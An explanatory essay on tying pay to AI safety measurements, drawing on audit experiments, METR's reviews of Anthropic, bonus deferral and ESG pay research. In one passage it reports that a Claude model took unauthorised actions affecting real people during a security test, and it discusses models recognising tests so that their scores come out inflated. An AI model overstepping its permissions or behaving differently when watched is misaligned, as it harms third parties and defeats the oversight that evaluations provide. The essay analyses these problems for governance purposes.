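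Auditors under the old system badly misreported pollution. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms alone can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting remained. For particles, 39 per cent of the audit readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

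About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

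The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped. Some of the changes also depend on each other. For example, an auditor who wants the factory's business next year still has a reason to be lenient, even if someone occasionally repeats her measurements.

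The AI companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Gujarat's experience suggests that they could instead pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. Repeating a fifth of the tests would catch most large-scale relabelling. Suppose the safety team has relabelled 30 failures as borderline, and each of the 1,000 answers has a 20 per cent chance of being checked by a second grader who can't see the original grades. The chance that she checks none of the 30 is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. She still has to recognise them as failures, which may be a matter of judgement.

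### How several checks add up

Different checks on the same figure combine in a similar way. If one check catches a false figure with probability *s*, it misses with probability 1 − *s*. If a second check is equally good and independent of the first, both miss with probability (1 − *s*)². The chance that all of *K* such checks miss is

(1 − *s*)^*K*.

If four independent checks each catch half of all false figures, 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, get past all of them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a paper on rewarding AI agents that work for someone over a long time, derives this as an upper limit on gaming, assuming that getting caught costs at least as much as gaming would have earned.

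More checks also reduce the penalty needed to deter people. If a false score would earn the team $100,000 and a single check catches half of all false scores, the penalty must be at least $100,000 to deter the team. With four such checks, each independent of the others, a penalty of about $6,700 is enough.

The limit is on accepted false figures as a share of all figures submitted. Their share of the accepted figures can be much higher. If a company submits 100 figures and 80 are false, four such checks let through about 5 false figures and the 20 true ones, so a fifth of the accepted figures are false.

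The formula fails when the checks have the same blind spot. Suppose that with probability *c* the checks all catch the false figure or all miss it, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that it gets through is then

*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*K*.

The table shows this chance for checks that each catch half of all false figures.

| Number of checks | Independent (*c* = 0) | Partly linked (*c* = 0.5) | Fully linked (*c* = 1) |
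|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 28% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 25% | 50% |

With partly linked checks, going from four to eight achieves very little, and no number of checks brings the chance below 25 per cent.

AI tests may well share a blind spot, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the others, and four sets of prompts from four suppliers could then all give the same inflated score. It is hard to tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, as a dispute between AISI and Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security test. Both organisations investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's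 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Rerunning the test wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in it, but a different kind of check, such as looking at real use, might.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

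An outside reviewer can check only what the company lets it see. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent and read examples left out of the public version, but they couldn't check the underlying records. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and the unpublished examples made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

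In May 2026, METR also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low (METR, 2026).

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can still require some redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from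 the company.

With this access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't fully check the work behind that review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

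These terms meet only some of the conditions in Gujarat. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money for this work. But Anthropic chose METR, and no second evaluator routinely repeats a random sample of METR's measurements.

Outside assessments can have fixed dates too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. A company that knew such a window in advance could put off a risky use of its agents until the window closed, though nothing suggests that any of the four did so.

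### Readings after release

A reading taken after release can show how a model treats real customers. The company could score a random sample of conversations from random days over the following year, which would be hard for the team or the model to prepare for. The days should vary because American training centres that had to report on trainees after three months learned to look after them just until the three-month mark.

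Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a seriously harmful answer, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A sample of a million would contain about 100, but software would have to do most of the grading, and it could make the same mistake every time.

Companies should also be able to correct old readings. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models only while compiling records to share with METR. By then, a company that tied a bonus to the count for the first half of the year might already have paid it.

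## Can pay be redesigned, or should it be left untied from safety figures?

Better measurement doesn't change what people gain from a higher reading, so a company may also have to change the payout rule. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argued that companies should stop basing pay on targets and instead make it rise in a straight line with performance. Under the kind of plan he describes as common, a manager earns no bonus below about 80 per cent of her target, a lump sum at that point, then more for each further gain up to a cap at around 120 per cent. Near either point, she can gain by moving results between years. Managers at one heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished assembling the machines in a warehouse there at great cost.

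If the bonus rises in a straight line with performance, a given result earns the same bonus wherever the company sets the target, so managers have no reason to argue for an easy one. The line has to be straight throughout, because a bend can reward managers for shifting results between years. Jensen gives the example of a plan that pays $10,000 at 80 per cent of target, $12,000 at 100 per cent and $20,000 at 120 per cent. A manager who hits the target every year averages $12,000, while one who shifts results to alternate between 80 and 120 per cent averages $15,000 for the same total result.

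In the hypothetical 31 December case, training the model on the test prompts raised its score from 87 to 97. That would earn the safety team $100,000 under the cliff and $10,000 under a linear rule of $1,000 a point, so the temptation is much smaller but still there. Jensen accepts that dishonest managers will still inflate their numbers under linear pay, and says the only answer is good controls and heavy penalties. Linear pay also doesn't remove cliffs outside the pay rule. If a model can't launch until it passes a safety threshold, or if promotions depend on reaching a target, staff can still gain a lot from the last prompt needed to get there.

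Jensen's evidence is mostly a collection of cases. He believes that ending target-based pay could raise productivity by 50 to 100 per cent where the problem exists, but this estimate rests on Donald Roy's 1952 account of a single machine shop. The office-equipment salespeople mainly worked harder for their lump-sum bonuses, so a company that switches to linear pay may lose some real effort. A safety team's last-minute effort is probably worth less than a salesperson's, though, because in late December the team has time only for patches.

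### How long to hold back the money

A linear bonus paid on 31 December still can't reflect anything that comes to light in March. Deferring the bonus lets the company wait for that news. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, worked out how long the wait should be. In their model, an employee does one piece of work, either carefully or carelessly. The company can't see which, but evidence arrives over time, as when a bank learns which of a loan officer's loans have defaulted. Waiting improves the evidence but costs the company money, because the employee is less patient than the company and wants a larger bonus if she has to wait for it.

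Suppose serious flaws come to light at a constant rate, which is higher after careless work, and the company pays only if none has surfaced by time *t*. The value of a clean record as evidence is

*I*(*t*) = 1 − P(clean record if careless) / P(clean record if careful) = 1 − e^(−δ*t*),

where δ is the difference between the two rates, in flaws per year. This starts at zero and rises towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. The 2019 working paper of *Only Time Will Tell* shows that if the job already pays more than the employee could get elsewhere, the company should wait until the percentage growth of *I*(*t*) has fallen to Δ*r*, the gap between the employee's discount rate and the company's. With constant rates, that happens at

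*t*\* = ln(1 + δ/Δ*r*) / δ.

If the gap is 10 percentage points a year, the best waits are as follows.

| Extra flaws per year after careless work (δ) | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 3.6 years |
| 4 | 11 months |

The wait is shorter for people with good offers elsewhere, because the company has to promise them a lot of money anyway, and the more money is at stake, the less evidence the company needs before paying. Suppose an engineer's pay package has to be worth $1 million, and working carefully rather than carelessly takes extra effort that she values at $200,000. Then *I*(*t*) has to reach only 0.2, which takes a little over five months with δ at 0.5.

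In the model, the employee can't influence what comes to light after she has done the work, but a safety team can, because it often decides how hard to look for flaws.

### What happened with bankers' bonuses

Banking regulators turned to deferring bonuses after the financial crisis of 2007–08, because banks had paid them on loans and trades that later failed. Mark Carney of the Bank of England said that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future", according to a 2019 presentation by Hoffmann and colleagues. The UK later required banks to defer bonuses for at least three to seven years, depending on the job, and to be able to claw them back for seven to ten. The rules covered 1,746 employees at Barclays.

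In October 2025 the regulators loosened these rules. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025) sets a minimum deferral of four years for everyone whose work has a material effect on a bank's risk. The previous maximum for senior managers was seven years, followed by 6 to 12 months in which they had to hold on to the award, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. Banks have to defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of the rest, so a banker with a £1 million bonus waits for £468,000 of it. Senior managers can also now receive the deferred money in instalments from the start, instead of waiting three years for the first one, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

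The regulators wanted simpler rules that would help banks recruit and would promote growth, according to the lawyers Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues (2025). Sam Woods, who heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, said the change would "cut red tape" without encouraging the reckless pay that contributed to the crisis (FStech, *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*). A think tank called it a "poor reading of the public mood" (Hinks, 2025, *Rule change means earlier bonuses for bankers*). None of these arguments concerns how quickly bad loans come to light, which should determine the wait in Hoffmann and colleagues' model. The new rules shorten the time a bonus is at risk, but they also strongly encourage banks to cut bonuses after failures of risk management, which may add to the reasons a banker can lose one.

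It is too early to measure the effect of the shorter wait, since no bonus first awarded under it has reached the end of its four years. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp doubted that the longer wait did much good. They point out that bankers may take too much risk because their shareholders want them to, for instance when shareholders expect the government to rescue the bank. Shareholders who are forced to defer bonuses can change the parts of pay that the rule doesn't cover, such as salaries or the size of the bonus, and earlier research found that banks did so. In their model, a moderate compulsory wait reliably reduces risk only for employees with lucrative offers elsewhere, and a very long one always backfires. They would rather make shareholders put up more of their own money.

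These results are theoretical and concern compulsory rules. A company that chooses to defer pay because it wants safer work has no reason to undo the effect elsewhere in the contract. But if an AI company's investors mainly wanted fast launches, a law that delayed its safety bonuses might only lead it to raise salaries or launch bonuses.

### A three-year bonus for a safety team

Suppose an AI company awards its safety team $90,000 for the score on 31 December, paid in three parts of $30,000 at the end of each of the next three years. If someone discovers a serious flaw that the model already had on the reading date, the company halves every part it hasn't yet paid. Suppose also that the model has one such flaw, and that if it is still hidden at the start of a year, there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will discover it that year.

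| When the flaw comes to light | Chance | Total paid to the team |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | $45,000 |
| Second year | 24% | $60,000 |
| Third year | 14.4% | $75,000 |
| Later or never | 21.6% | $90,000 |

The team receives $62,640 on average, so the hidden flaw costs it about $27,400. If the company had paid everything on 31 December, the flaw would have cost the team nothing.

AI companies have an advantage over banks, which often can't tell whether a loan failed through carelessness or bad luck. An AI company can keep an exact copy of the model and try the harmful request on it. That should settle most arguments about whether the flaw was there on the reading date, though not about whether it was serious.

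The bigger difficulty is that AI companies may replace a model within months. If this one is retired after six months and nobody tests it again, the flaw has only about a 23 per cent chance of being found, and its expected cost to the team falls from $27,400 to about $10,100. A three-year wait then does little more than a six-month wait would. The company could keep testing a stored copy of the model, or it could count flaws that also appear in the model's successors, which often share its training data and methods. But counting those flaws would mean that the team that built the first model lost money partly because a later team failed to fix the problem.

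Three years may also be longer than most discoveries need. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about two months after it happened, and Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models after about seven months. A one-year wait would have caught both, but two cases are a small sample, and both are incidents that somebody found. Harm from a stolen model or from help with a weapon could take much longer to appear. In the 2019 working paper, when evidence arrives in two separate bursts, the best contract for someone with good offers elsewhere can have one early payment and one late one. By that reasoning, an AI company might pay most of a safety bonus after a year and hold back a smaller part for much longer.

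### Clawback, judgement and rewards for bad news

With a clawback, the company can pay the whole $90,000 at once and recover part of it if someone later finds a flaw. This can cover flaws that surface after the last deferred payment would have been made. But the company has to get the money from people who may have spent it or left, and who have a strong incentive to argue that the flaw was minor. Withholding money is easier than recovering it, so a clawback is more useful as a backup to deferral than as a replacement.

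Both methods give people a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the team finds the flaw itself just after receiving the first $30,000. If it reports the flaw, it loses half of the remaining $60,000, which is $30,000. If it says nothing, there is a 40 per cent chance that someone else finds the flaw in the second year, which costs the team $30,000, and a 24 per cent chance that this happens in the third, which costs $15,000. The expected loss from silence is therefore

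0.40 × 30,000 + 0.24 × 15,000 = $15,600.

The team saves $14,400 on average by staying silent, while customers keep using a model with a serious flaw. The company can encourage reporting by cutting the unpaid parts by only a quarter when the team reports the flaw itself, because reporting then costs the team $15,000. But this also makes it cheaper to leave a flaw in place on the reading date and report it later, so the company accepts somewhat less care before 31 December in exchange for more honesty afterwards.

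The company could go further and pay for reports. In its 2018 memorandum, the American workplace safety regulator suggested rewarding workers who identify unsafe conditions. Such a reward encourages people to report problems, whereas a bonus for few or no incidents penalises a team that looks hard for them. But paying for reports can also produce many trivial ones, as Transocean's daily quota of safety cards did. An engineer who earns $5,000 for each serious flaw might also leave one in the model to find later. The company can limit both problems by paying according to severity, having someone else confirm each flaw, and not paying people for flaws in their own work. Even then, the number of reports is no better than a count of incidents for judging whether the model is getting safer.

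The board can also drop the formula and judge the year's work as a whole, as Microsoft's does for security. The team then has no cutoff at 90 to aim for, but it still has a reason to impress the board. Directors can be too kind to executives they know well, and Transocean's pay committee was most lenient in the year with the most deaths.

### The case for tying pay to safety

If executives earn money for higher revenue, faster launches and a rising share price but not for safety, supporters of safety-linked pay expect them to put safety second whenever it conflicts with those goals. In 2024, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security, saying it wanted to hold them accountable. At about the same time, its chief executive told staff to choose security if they had to trade it off against another priority. On this view, such an instruction is easier to believe when the people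 giving it could lose pay over security.

The most encouraging evidence comes from tying executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, followed the companies in the S&P 500 index from 2004 to 2013, as the share that did this rose from 12 to 37 per cent. They compared each company before and after the change, allowing for its size, profitability and other pay. They found that toxic emissions fell by 8.7 per cent and market value rose by 3.1 per cent relative to assets. Profits did not clearly rise until the third year.

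Flammer and colleagues think such goals direct managers' attention to people who matter to the company in the long run but have little power over it now. They cite a survey in which 78 per cent of executives said they would give up a worthwhile project if pursuing it meant missing the quarter's expected earnings. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Companies did more for the environment and local communities, which had been easy to neglect, while the gain for employees and customers was small enough to be due to chance. The effects were also stronger where the goals made up a larger share of pay.

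A company might tie pay to an emissions goal when it already plans to cut emissions. To account for this, Flammer and colleagues used state laws that let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Companies became more likely to adopt such goals after their state passed one of these laws, and the effects estimated this way were almost the same as the original estimates. But only Texas and Nebraska passed such a law during the period, and the law itself could have led directors to cut emissions regardless of what their pay depended on.

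Other research has found a similar result for emissions but not for value. According to *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein found in 2023 that companies that linked pay to climate goals later cut emissions, with no effect on operating performance or the share price.

### The case against

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, argue that tying pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals mostly gives chief executives an easy way to earn more. The goals they examined range from injury rates to workforce diversity. They read the 2020 pay disclosures of 97 of the largest American companies and found that slightly more than half used such goals. Only about a quarter of those companies disclosed the goals' weight, which was usually between 1.5 and 3 per cent of the chief executive's pay.

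They argue that an outsider can judge such a bonus only if the company states a clear goal, publishes the result and gives enough background to show whether the goal was hard to reach. Just nine companies published results for any of these goals, and only one, the electricity company Exelon, met all the conditions. It published targets and results for the length and frequency of power cuts over three years, and explained that its targets matched the best quarter of the industry. ConocoPhillips, an oil company, reported its lowest injury rate on record and called itself "Best-in-Class" without giving the starting point or saying what the phrase meant.

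Bebchuk and Tallarita also object that any list of goals is too narrow. Employees care about fair treatment as well as injuries, but injuries are easier to count, which is Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem again. Executives may also meet a goal without helping anyone, for instance by outsourcing low-paid jobs to raise average pay. Shareholders can at least vote on executives' pay, but the workers and neighbours these goals are supposed to protect usually can't.

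The pay consultant Ira Kay replied that boards adopt these goals because investors want them and because looking after such groups is "essential to [company] survival and success", according to the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*. Kay's firm advises companies on executive pay, so he has an interest in the answer. His reply also explains only why boards adopt the goals, which doesn't help an outsider check what an executive achieved.

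The two objections partly weaken each other. A goal that decides 2 per cent of someone's pay is unlikely to make them neglect everything else, so distortion is a serious worry only where the weight is large. Bebchuk and Tallarita didn't measure whether injuries or emissions changed, so their study doesn't contradict the fall in emissions that Flammer and colleagues found. A safety bonus could also pass their test and still be a poor one. Transocean's 2010 formula had clear targets and disclosed results, but it left out the danger of a blowout.

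### Cash for the people who judge risk

Another view is that the people who decide whether a model is safe should have no financial stake in the answer. AI companies pay many of their staff largely in shares, including those who test models for danger. Suppose an evaluator holds $3 million of her company's shares and expects a delayed launch to lower the price by 5 per cent. Recommending the delay costs her $150,000, even if nobody at the company pressures her. If the company paid her the same amount in cash, the delay would cost her nothing. Anthropic already accepts this reasoning for outsiders, since it says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

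The cost would be modest if the change covered only evaluators. Replacing $600,000 of shares a year for each of 50 people would take $30 million a year in cash. The company would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into the job if it meant giving up the chance of a large gain.

An evaluator who holds shares may notice a problem, think of her $150,000 and decide that the evidence is too weak to mention. Some people object that shares make a warning more convincing, because colleagues will take an alarm more seriously from someone who loses money by raising it. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator more if she is paid the same way they are. Both effects may be real, but they only help if she gives the warning.

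Cash pay also leaves an evaluator dependent on managers for her job and her next promotion, so it matters whether she can stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that a safety commitment needs authority to pause, money to sustain the delay and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. He suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, its promises to customers and its staff's pay. The right to pause is of little use if a delay of that length would cause a financial crisis.

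Sharma reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers create anyway. The chief executive, like each of the other founders, holds at least 231 million shares, so a one-dollar fall in the share price costs him at least $231 million on paper. Paying evaluators in cash would make their advice more independent, but it wouldn't change the financial interests of the chief executive, who can overrule them.

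### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on how well anyone can measure AI safety. Flammer and colleagues' best result concerns toxic emissions, which are themselves the harm, so a real reduction helps whatever the executive's motive. The four-hour target in English hospitals worked for a similar reason. Most AI safety scores measure harm much less directly, and Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks gives little reason to think that a higher score reliably means a safer product. The evidence for linking pay to results therefore applies better to repair times than to a score on a known set of prompts.

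Supporters also assume that the board setting and checking the goal will choose a demanding target, while critics assume it will want to be generous. Current practice looks closer to what the critics assume, because Microsoft's board scores security without publishing a scale. The critics' objection is strongest where the people who earn the bonus also run the test, and it could weaken if AI companies gave up control of the measurement, as factories did in the Gujarat experiment.

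Supporters face a harder problem when an executive's other incentives are strong. If she owns a million shares and an early launch would raise the price by $5, she gains $5 million by launching early, and the threat of losing a $1 million safety bonus won't stop her. A $6 million bonus might, but it would also give her a strong reason to keep anyone from finding a flaw before the reading date. Microsoft's security payment is too small to do much good or harm. A company can also make a rushed launch worth less to her without giving her a safety figure to distort, for example by paying no launch bonus and making her hold her shares for several more years.
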